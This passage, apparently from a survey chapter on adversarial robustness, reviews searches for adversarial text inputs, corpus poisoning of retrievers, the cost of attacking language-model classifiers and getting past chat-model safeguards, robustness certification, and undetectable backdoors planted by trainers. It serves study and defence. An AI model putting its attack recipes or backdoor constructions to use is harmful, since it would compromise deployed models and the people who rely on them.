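In a smooth network, the main error in the gradient's estimate is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the embeddings and H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the error grows with curvature and with the square of the jump's size. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors of this kind inside language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one internal component with its output on a slightly different prompt, then compared the true effect on the model's answer with the gradient's estimate. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and the task. They changed internal activations rather than word embeddings, but the jumps are of the same kind.

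A search depends more on ranking the effects correctly than on estimating their sizes, and the rankings were somewhat more accurate. Rank correlations between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The highest was on a task where the estimated sizes were off by 52 percent.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the altered component. Curvature at the component itself had almost no correlation with the error (0.04), so an attacker can't tell from the first layer alone how far to trust an estimate. One known source of error is attention, the part of a language model that decides how much weight each token gives to the others. *AtP** (2024) found the linear estimate particularly poor where these weights are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a token has a single rival and gets a weight of 0.999. The slope there is about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that lowering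 the token's score by 10 will cut its weight by 0.01, but the weight actually falls to 0.04.

Adding the second-order term to the estimate often helps. It cut the error from 18 to 12 percent on one task with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but on another model it overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. It is of little use in a search over words, because each candidate needs its own correction, which takes more computation than getting the exact answer from a single forward pass.

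Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested the estimate on real token swaps in attacks on retrievers, which turn questions and passages into vectors and return the passages that best match a question. The gradient picked the best replacement token 9 percent of the time and came within the top ten 58 percent of the time. This makes it unreliable for choosing a token outright but very useful for narrowing the candidates, since a random guess from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens would be right 0.003 percent of the time.

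### Shortlisting by gradient and checking directly

The usual remedy is to shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, run the network on each, and keep the one that actually works best. In the example, the shortlist would have needed at least three tokens to include "watchable".

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much the checking adds. They changed up to 30 percent of the tokens in encyclopedia text to raise GPT-2's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The loss was 3.92 on unaltered text and 8.91 when they used the token the gradient ranked highest at each position. It passed 11 with shortlists of 50 and 100 tokens, and was highest, at 11.65, with 100. Each extra candidate added 0.22 to the loss at the start and only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

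Random swaps raised the loss to about 8.5, so the gradient's unchecked first choice did little better than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient, because the attack discarded any swap that failed to raise the loss, so it may have changed fewer tokens. Random swaps at the same positions did about two thirds as much damage as the full attack with a shortlist of 50. Swapping in a random word is a large change in itself, unlike adding random noise to an image. The checked search still beat random swaps on all six models that Chan and colleagues tried.

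Checking candidates takes most of the computation. In a text of 128 tokens, changing 30 percent means changing 38 positions, so a shortlist of 50 candidates for each position requires 1,900 forward passes and only 38 backward passes. Trying all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at those positions would take 1.9 million forward passes. Su and colleagues checked 150 candidates at each of 2,000 steps to write one 30-token passage, for a total of 300,000 forward passes. That is about thirty times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image for which it finds no adversarial version. They wanted a passage that would match as many questions as possible, which is harder than changing one answer.

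The choice of which candidates to check also matters. The older method took 150 candidates for one randomly chosen position. Su and colleagues took the best five for each of the 30 positions, and moved on to the next five if none of them helped. In a comparison of candidate sets, theirs contained the best candidate more than 85 percent of the time, compared with less than 13 percent for the older method. *GlitchMiner* (2024) restricts the search to tokens with nearby embeddings, where the estimate is more accurate and large batches of checks are unnecessary, but this excludes distant words like "watchable". *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) applies a related idea to internal components, using a few direct measurements to correct the estimates for the rest.

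### What a gradient search misses

When the budget is small enough, a program can try every permitted text, which is never possible with images at the usual budgets. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni did this for classifiers of news topics and film reviews in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), and compared the result with that of HotFlip, a gradient search, over the same texts. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with ordinary training. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of vulnerable texts for which HotFlip found an adversarial input.

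| Classifier and permitted edits | No attack | Gradient search | Every text tried | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, characters: swap neighbours, mistype | 87.5 | 71.5 | 60.1 | 58 |
| News, characters: delete, mistype | 87.5 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 34 |
| News, characters: insert, mistype | 87.5 | 79.1 | 59.0 | 29 |
| Reviews, characters: swap neighbours, mistype | 77.0 | 36.5 | 23.0 | 75 |
| Reviews, characters: delete, mistype | 77.0 | 50.7 | 25.8 | 51 |
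| Reviews, words: delete minor words, use synonyms | 82.4 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 75 |

For the film reviews in the fifth row, an evaluator relying on the gradient search would have reported twice the true robust accuracy. On the networks that read characters, the search did worst with deletions and insertions. These shift every later character by one place, so a single edit has to be estimated as a long series of swaps, and the errors in those swaps add up.

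Training a network on the adversarial inputs that a search finds can widen the gap between its accuracy under that search and its true accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the film-review network on inputs that HotFlip had found with insertions and mistypings. Accuracy under HotFlip rose from 51.0 to 70.4 percent, but true accuracy rose only from 24.4 to 33.4 percent. More than half of the apparent gain came from adversarial inputs becoming harder for HotFlip to find. On the news classifier, the same kind of training left a gap of only one to three points.

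Checking every variant of a text soon becomes impractical. A 300-character text has about 20 billion variants with up to four deletions and one mistyping. A 56-token review has at most 68,002 variants if the only edits allowed are up to four deletions of minor words and two synonym substitutions.

### Searching without gradients

Text suits gradient-free searches even better than images do, because a short text has few words to replace and few permitted substitutes for each. Yoo and colleagues compared such searches on Google's language model BERT, which they had trained as a classifier. A full greedy search tries every permitted substitute for every word, keeps the best and repeats. Faster versions first rank the words by importance, then go through them once in that order. They can measure a word's importance by the length of the gradient at that word, or by how much the score changes when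 that word is deleted.

The table shows the success rate in percent and the average number of queries per successful attack, for Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 altered texts at once and recombines them.

| Search | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries | Sentence pairs, success | Sentence pairs, queries |
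|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, random order | 72.3 | 279 | 82.6 | 30 |
| One pass, ordered by gradient | 77.6 | 189 | 68.4 | 25 |
| One pass, ordered by deletion | 91.9 | 364 | 84.8 | 47 |
| Full greedy search | 93.2 | 3,668 | 87.3 | 77 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6 | 62,346 | 89.1 | 398 |

On the sentence pairs, ordering the words by gradient was worse than ordering them at random. The gradient did slightly better than deletion on a set of film reviews, but Yoo and colleagues found that the gradient-free rankings matched or beat it in most of their tests. An attacker who can only query a text classifier therefore loses very little by not having gradients. Su and colleagues saw a larger advantage for gradients in their harder task. One retriever returned their passage for 81 percent of test questions, compared with 31 percent for a passage built from random candidates. For another retriever,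 the figures were 92.5 and 80 percent.

Elaborate searches use many more queries than simple ones but succeed only slightly more often. On Yelp, the particle swarm needed 17 times as many queries as the greedy search, and its success rate was 3.4 percentage points higher. A proof cited in the 2019 survey partly explains why the gain is small. It shows that, for certain convolutional and recurrent text classifiers, a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) tried estimating a gradient from queries to neighbouring tokens and moving the result to the nearest real token, and concluded that simple heuristics suffice.

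The rules on permitted words matter far more. The greedy search succeeded on 93.2 percent of the Yelp reviews with one source of synonyms and on 39.5 percent with another that had stricter checks on meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two swaps between very similar words, and found adversarial inputs for just 2 percent of film reviews. In one of these, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label for a scathing review. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), which used different rules, reports that changing a single word works as well as more complicated attacks on ordinary classifiers.

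### What the search costs on language models

Each query to a large language model takes much more computation than a query to a small image classifier, but searches can still cost little. *FlipJev* (2026) reports 28 gradient-free searches for short additions that would change a model's yes-or-no decision about an email. Together they took 47,183 queries and cost $2.48. Eleven succeeded, at an average cost of about 23 cents per success.

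Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the computation used in an attack as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, then searched for ten tokens to add to the end of a text, using gradients to shortlist candidates and checking those directly. On spam detection with the Pythia models, one millionth of the pretraining computation was enough for the attack to succeed on half the emails. Pythia's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as a forward pass. A millionth of the pretraining computation therefore equals about 3,000 forward passes on a 300-token email, whatever the size of the model.

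Larger models take more computation to attack because each pass through the model takes more, but size alone did not reliably make them robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training had a more consistent effect. After training that used 0.001 percent of the pretraining computation, the same attack on the spam classifiers succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. But at every size tested, when the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could maintain a 2 percent success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear. Training against tokens added at the end of a text did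 not reliably protect any model against tokens added at the beginning.

The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the estimated cost of reliably getting past safeguards against misuse varied more than a hundredfold among four leading chat models. Search methods are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones.

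## What a failed search does and does not prove

A failed search leaves open whether an adversarial input exists, and only a proof, called a certificate, can rule one out. For a whole test set, attacks and certificates bracket the true figure:

$$\text{certified share}\;\le\;\text{truly robust share}\;\le\;\text{share that survives attack}$$

Better attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy, and better proofs can only raise the certified accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a single adversarial input inside a certified region refutes the certificate, but not a robust accuracy of 45 percent, which already allows for failures on the other 55 percent of inputs.

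### Proving robustness by cases

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so one can verify a small network exactly by treating each combination of switches as a separate case. Suppose that the margin depends on changes u and v to two input values, each between −1 and 1:

$$m(u,v)=3-\max(0,\,u+v)-\max(0,\,u-v)$$

With no change, the margin is 3. The two units give four cases:

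| First unit | Second unit | Margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 − 2u | 1 |
| on | off | 3 − u − v | 1 |
| off | on | 3 − u + v | 1 |
| off | off | 3 | 3 |

The margin is linear in each case, so its smallest value lies at a corner of the region the case covers, and standard software can find it. The margin never falls below 1, which proves that no adversarial input exists within this budget.

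The number of cases doubles with every unit that might switch. A hundred such units give about 10^30 cases, and an image classifier can have many thousands. Verifiers therefore look for bounds that take less computation and settle many cases together. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), interval bound propagation takes the least computation. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries both forward, layer by layer.

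In the example, u + v and u − v both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This bound is correct, but it does not prove the network robust because it is negative. The intervals allow both units to reach 2 at once, although the first does so only when v is 1 and the second only when v is −1. With a budget of 0.7, each output is at most 1.4, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the network is proved robust. Intervals can prove robustness only up to a budget of 0.75, although the network is robust up to 1.5.

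The leading verifiers combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They start with a bound that is quick to compute and split a unit into its two cases only if that bound is too weak. If the first unit in the example is off, the margin is at least 3 − 2 = 1 whatever the second unit does, so the verifier doesn't need to split that branch again. It finishes after three cases instead of four, and in a large network it can skip an enormous number of cases.

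Interval bounds are looser in deep networks because each layer adds slack. If the absolute weights into every unit add up to 10, an interval can become ten times as wide at each layer. A budget of 8/255 gives an interval about 0.06 wide at each pixel, which could grow to more than 600,000 after seven layers. Interval bounds are therefore useless for deep networks unless training has kept them narrow.

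### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same network

Certified training includes the interval bounds in the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a loss with two parts. The first lowers the worst loss that the intervals allow, which is never less than the true worst loss. The second trains the network so that its answers on attacked images match those of an adversarially trained "teacher" on the unaltered images. De Palma also used such a teacher, but matched the networks' internal features. Training with bounds tighter than intervals usually gives worse results, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth.

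The table shows results in percent for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row is the teacher network from Melis and colleagues. SortNet, an earlier network they include for comparison, has an architecture that limits its slope.

| Network | Unaltered | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Melis and colleagues | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Certified training, Melis and colleagues | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
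| Certified training, De Palma | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |

In the second row, the two bounds are close. AutoAttack finds no adversarial input for 3,669 of the 10,000 test images, and the verifier proves that 3,584 of them have none. AutoAttack therefore missed an adversarial input for at most 85 images.

In the first row, the two figures are 42 points apart. Melis and colleagues tried the verifier on only ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and it proved none of them robust. In De Palma's larger test, on a similar adversarially trained network, the verifier certified none of the first 500 images with up to ten minutes for each, although the network kept 41.62 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set.

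Some images in that gap may be robust but too hard to certify in the time allowed, while others may have adversarial inputs that AutoAttack missed. The second row suggests that AutoAttack misses few, but only for networks whose training made them easy to bound, and such networks may also be easy to attack thoroughly. Years of attacks on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, described earlier, have reduced its accuracy only a little further. This is good evidence, though not proof, that most of its measured robustness is real.

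The same uncertainty applies to the public leaderboard, where the best accuracy under attack at this budget is about 74 percent, nearly twice SortNet's certified accuracy.

SortNet's certificates need no case analysis, because no score in such a network can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, can lower the correct score by at most 0.031 and raise another by the same amount. If the correct score leads every other by more than 0.063, no change of this size can alter the classification. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations against changes of this size.

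Making a network certifiable greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The certified network of Melis and colleagues is 20 percentage points less accurate on them than its teacher. The loss is smaller at a perturbation size of 2/255, where their certified network has an accuracy of 79.21 percent on unaltered images and 68.39 percent under AutoAttack, with a certified accuracy of 65.08 percent.

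*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* shows that a network's robust accuracy, which is an average, can stay almost unchanged while some inputs become far easier to attack. The auditor picks training images close to a decision boundary, relabels each as the most likely wrong class, trains the network and then searches for a change to the image that restores the original label. With 1 percent of the images relabelled and standard adversarial training, this search succeeded on 91.10 percent of the images that the network had learned to mislabel. An attack on ordinary images at the same budget succeeded on 36.82 percent. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the search pushes each image back towards its true class.

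### Mistakes in the verifier

A certificate can be wrong if the verifier that produced it is faulty. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven verifiers on tasks with fixed time limits. A verifier gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers generally did not know the right answers. If two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported an adversarial input had to produce it. A false proof could therefore pass unnoticed if no verifier found an adversarial input.

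In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set of small image transformers, but the proofs later turned out to be faulty. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of tasks with known answers. They trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 input values. For each of ten inputs per network, they chose one altered version at random and trained the network to get that version wrong by a tiny margin, while using adversarial training to make the network answer correctly everywhere else within the budget.

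Zhou and colleagues then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. For 206 of the 260 inputs, neither attack found any adversarial input, although they had planted one. Three of the verifiers wrongly reported that some of these 206 inputs were proven safe. In two of them, the error came from shared code that assumed neighbouring averaging windows never overlap, and its developers have since corrected it.

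The planted inputs are hard to find because the misclassified regions around them are so small. In one network with 25 input values and a budget of 0.5, the planted inputs were on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. If a region extends only that far in every direction, it fills about one part in 10^82 of the permitted space, and the gradients outside it may not lead there. Five million gradient steps can therefore miss an adversarial input even with only 25 input values. However, Zhou and colleagues had to train the network to have such inputs, and nothing in ordinary training favors them.

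### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody has an efficient method of finding solutions in every case. An efficient method for one of these problems would give an efficient method for all of them.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and rules such as "x₁ is yes, or x₂ is no, or x₃ is yes". Each variable becomes an input value, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. One ReLU then checks the rule:

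$$\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3\big)$$

This term is 1 if the answers break the rule and 0 if they satisfy it. Each variable x also has a term, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1 and so penalises answers such as "half yes". The margin is the sum of all these terms minus ½. The search starts with every value at ½, where the margin is positive, and may change each value by up to ½.

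If the puzzle has a solution, that solution is an adversarial input, because it makes every term zero and the margin −½. If the puzzle has no solution, every set of yes-or-no answers breaks at least one rule. Moving partway towards another answer adds at least as much in penalties as it removes for breaking that rule, so the margin never falls below ½. A program that could always tell whether such a network has an adversarial input could therefore tell whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution.

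An approximate answer is also hard to guarantee. Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that no efficient algorithm can always estimate the smallest adversarial change, measured in the ℓ1 norm, to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network with n neurons, unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. That factor is about 7 for a thousand neurons and 14 for a million.

These theorems are consistent with attacks that succeed in seconds, because the theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, including ones built to encode a puzzle. A network trained on photographs need not be among them, and for networks with random weights, one gradient step is provably enough to find an adversarial input under the conditions given earlier. An ordinary network also has so many adversarial inputs that a search can succeed by running into any one of them. That input proves that the image can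 be attacked, so there is no need to check the remaining cases.

Certification becomes difficult when searches fail, as they did for De Palma's 500 images, because a proof then has to rule out every case. The theorems show that no efficient method works for all networks unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently. They do not show that every method would have difficulty certifying these particular images.

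### Hiding adversarial inputs behind a signature

Cryptography can make adversarial inputs hard to find by design. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) described classifiers that have adversarial inputs within a small distance, but no efficient attacker can find them.

The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can produce a signature, which is a short string of bits, for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

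Start with any classifier that has adversarial inputs. In the new task, every image comes with a signature and the public key for checking it. The new classifier checks the signature, gives the old classifier's answer if it is valid, and otherwise rejects the input as tampered with. The budget is the number of bits that an attacker may change, and each kind of change runs into an obstacle:

- Altering the image invalidates the signature, and the attacker cannot forge a new one.
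- Finding another valid signature for the same image does not change the answer.
- Substituting a public key whose signing key the attacker knows would work, but the task stores the public key in an error-correcting code. The code has so much redundancy that the original key survives any change within the budget.

Suppose that changing 10 bits of an image fools the old classifier, that a signature has 512 bits, and that the stored key survives up to 1,000 changed bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power could change the 10 bits and try all 10^154 possible signatures until one was valid. The result would differ from the original in at most 522 bits, well within the limit of 1,000. The adversarial input therefore exists, but finding it would require forging a signature. The classifier contains no secret, so access to its weights does not help the attacker forge one.

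Some systems, such as a car that has to respond to a traffic sign, cannot reject an input. Garg and colleagues gave a second construction for such systems, with a classifier that always returns one of two answers. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds about half the time.

The signature provides all the protection in the first construction, and the classifier behind it is as fragile as before. The protection also depends on how much the attacker may change. Anyone can generate a new pair of keys, so an attacker who may replace the stored key as well as the image can sign the altered image. Ordinary photographs have no such signature, and ordinary networks do not check for one. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification. Gradient searches succeed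 almost every time on undefended networks, which suggests that this protection does not arise by accident.

They also proved a converse. Suppose that efficient attackers succeed less often than computationally unlimited ones against some family of classifiers, on data that a program can generate efficiently. Then a program can also efficiently generate logic puzzles that almost always have solutions, but no efficient program can find those solutions. An unconditional proof of such a gap would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. So for now, any claim that adversarial inputs exist beyond the reach of every efficient search has to rest on an unproved assumption.

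### Backdoors that only the trainer can use

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied how whoever trains a network could find adversarial inputs that others can't. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get it approved.

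Their first construction works for any classifier and again uses signatures. The company adds a component that checks the fine details of the input for a valid signature. If there is one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers as before. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot efficiently find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing some backdoored inputs does not help them make others. This guarantee relies on the same assumption as the result of Garg and colleagues. It does not cover someone who reads the weights, because they might notice the extra component.

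The backdoor adds a second set of adversarial inputs that only whoever planted it can find, but it leaves the original network's own adversarial inputs in place. If the bank's classifier is an ordinary undefended network, a gradient search will find those original inputs as easily as before.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of cosines with random weights and training adjusts only the layer after it. Each unit computes

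$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

where g is a random vector and b a random number. The company chooses a secret direction s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as ½, 1½ or −½. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period or an odd multiple of it. Every unit changes sign, and so does the output. The company runs the training itself honestly and tampers only with the random numbers.

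To anyone who doesn't know s, the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian ones. Telling the two kinds apart is called continuous learning with errors, and an efficient way to do it would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much modern cryptography relies on those problems being hard. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues assume instead that no efficient program can detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of very noisy data (sparse PCA).

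Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. Every input to the resulting backdoored classifier has an adversarial input nearby, but no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An efficient search for adversarial inputs must therefore fail on the backdoored classifier, because success would distinguish the two. A correct and efficient verifier can't often certify the robust classifier either, because it never certifies the backdoored one and its answers would then tell them apart.

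The argument applies only to training methods that allow such a backdoor. A sound verifier has shown that, for 35.84 percent of the test images, no change within 8/255 alters the answer of the certified network of Melis and colleagues. No backdoor can work on those images within that budget, whoever trained the network. The lack of certificates for adversarially trained networks does not suggest that they contain backdoors, since proofs also fail on honestly trained networks.

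### What later work found about the backdoors

A backdoor can be undetectable even if adversarial inputs are easy to find without its key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed how well an attacker could do without the key. For the cosine network, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the company no special power, because the honest version of the network is just as easy to attack.

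The white-box constructions also cover few networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pre-trained network has fixed weights with no such distribution, so there is no clear standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like. Later researchers extended the idea to arbitrary networks and language models using obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible while preserving what it does, but this is still impractical. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether someone could build the cosine backdoor with ordinary numerical software instead of specialised cryptographic tools.

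Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that gives its owner provably more power than anyone else to find pairs of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. These are the reverse of the usual adversarial inputs, because the output stays almost the same when it should change. The first layer of their networks multiplies the n input values by a random matrix to produce a smaller number, m, of values, and training does not change this matrix. The trainer picks a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input then barely affects the output.

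With n = 3,072 inputs and m = 100 outputs from the first layer, a random pattern changes each output by about 55. Ignoring constant factors, the best known efficient method finds a pattern that changes each by at most about 10, while the secret pattern changes them by about 0.00000003. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient attacker can find a pattern that changes the outputs by nearly so little. When n is much larger than m, even a test with unlimited computation can hardly detect the tampering. At this size the theorem is weak, because it only limits the test's advantage to the order of √(m/n), or about 0.18, before logarithmic factors.

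The theorem also implies that a network can have inputs that efficient search cannot find, even if nobody planted them. A random matrix with nothing planted in it still has patterns that almost cancel, and under the same assumption no efficient program can find them. The result requires whole-number inputs, a first layer that stays random, and later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Common image classifiers instead train their first layer, which usually expands the colour channels rather than compressing them. The theorem also does not cover small changes that cause large errors, which gradient searches find easily.

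Backdoors matter to anyone who tests a network trained by someone else. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can remain after further training. Adding random noise to each input before classifying it can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the user knows a limit on the size of the trainer's changes. The user can also require the trainer to prove that it followed the agreed procedure with honestly generated random numbers, but the proof takes much more computation than the training itself.

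### When the trainer faces the hard problem

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes a task in which the trainer faces the hard computation, rather than the attacker as in the cryptographic constructions. A robust classifier exists for this task, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but finding it takes too much computation.

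A small number of examples is enough because each one can rule out many bad classifiers at once. The number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so for 2^3,072 candidates it is proportional to 3,072. The method used in the proof compares every candidate with the data, which would take exponentially long.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that a broad range of methods that learn from statistics of the data can need exponentially many statistics to find a robust classifier, even if each is extremely accurate. They constructed two classes of data that both look like Gaussian noise in almost every direction. The classes are far apart only within a small hidden set of directions, and even there their averages, variances and many higher statistics match those of Gaussian noise, so a learner gets almost no information from any one statistic.

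Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's proof that training a robust classifier can be computationally hard covers most known training methods, including the usual forms of gradient descent, which work from averages over the data. It does not cover every possible algorithm. They believe the task is hard in general but could not prove it. They also constructed the data specifically for the proof, and nothing in the slow but steady gains of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 suggests that photographs have the same structure.

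Even where training a robust classifier is intractable, that does not make an attack harder. In the constructed task, an efficient learner can still find a linear classifier that is accurate but not robust. An attacker can then find an adversarial input with a single gradient step, which takes one forward and one backward pass.
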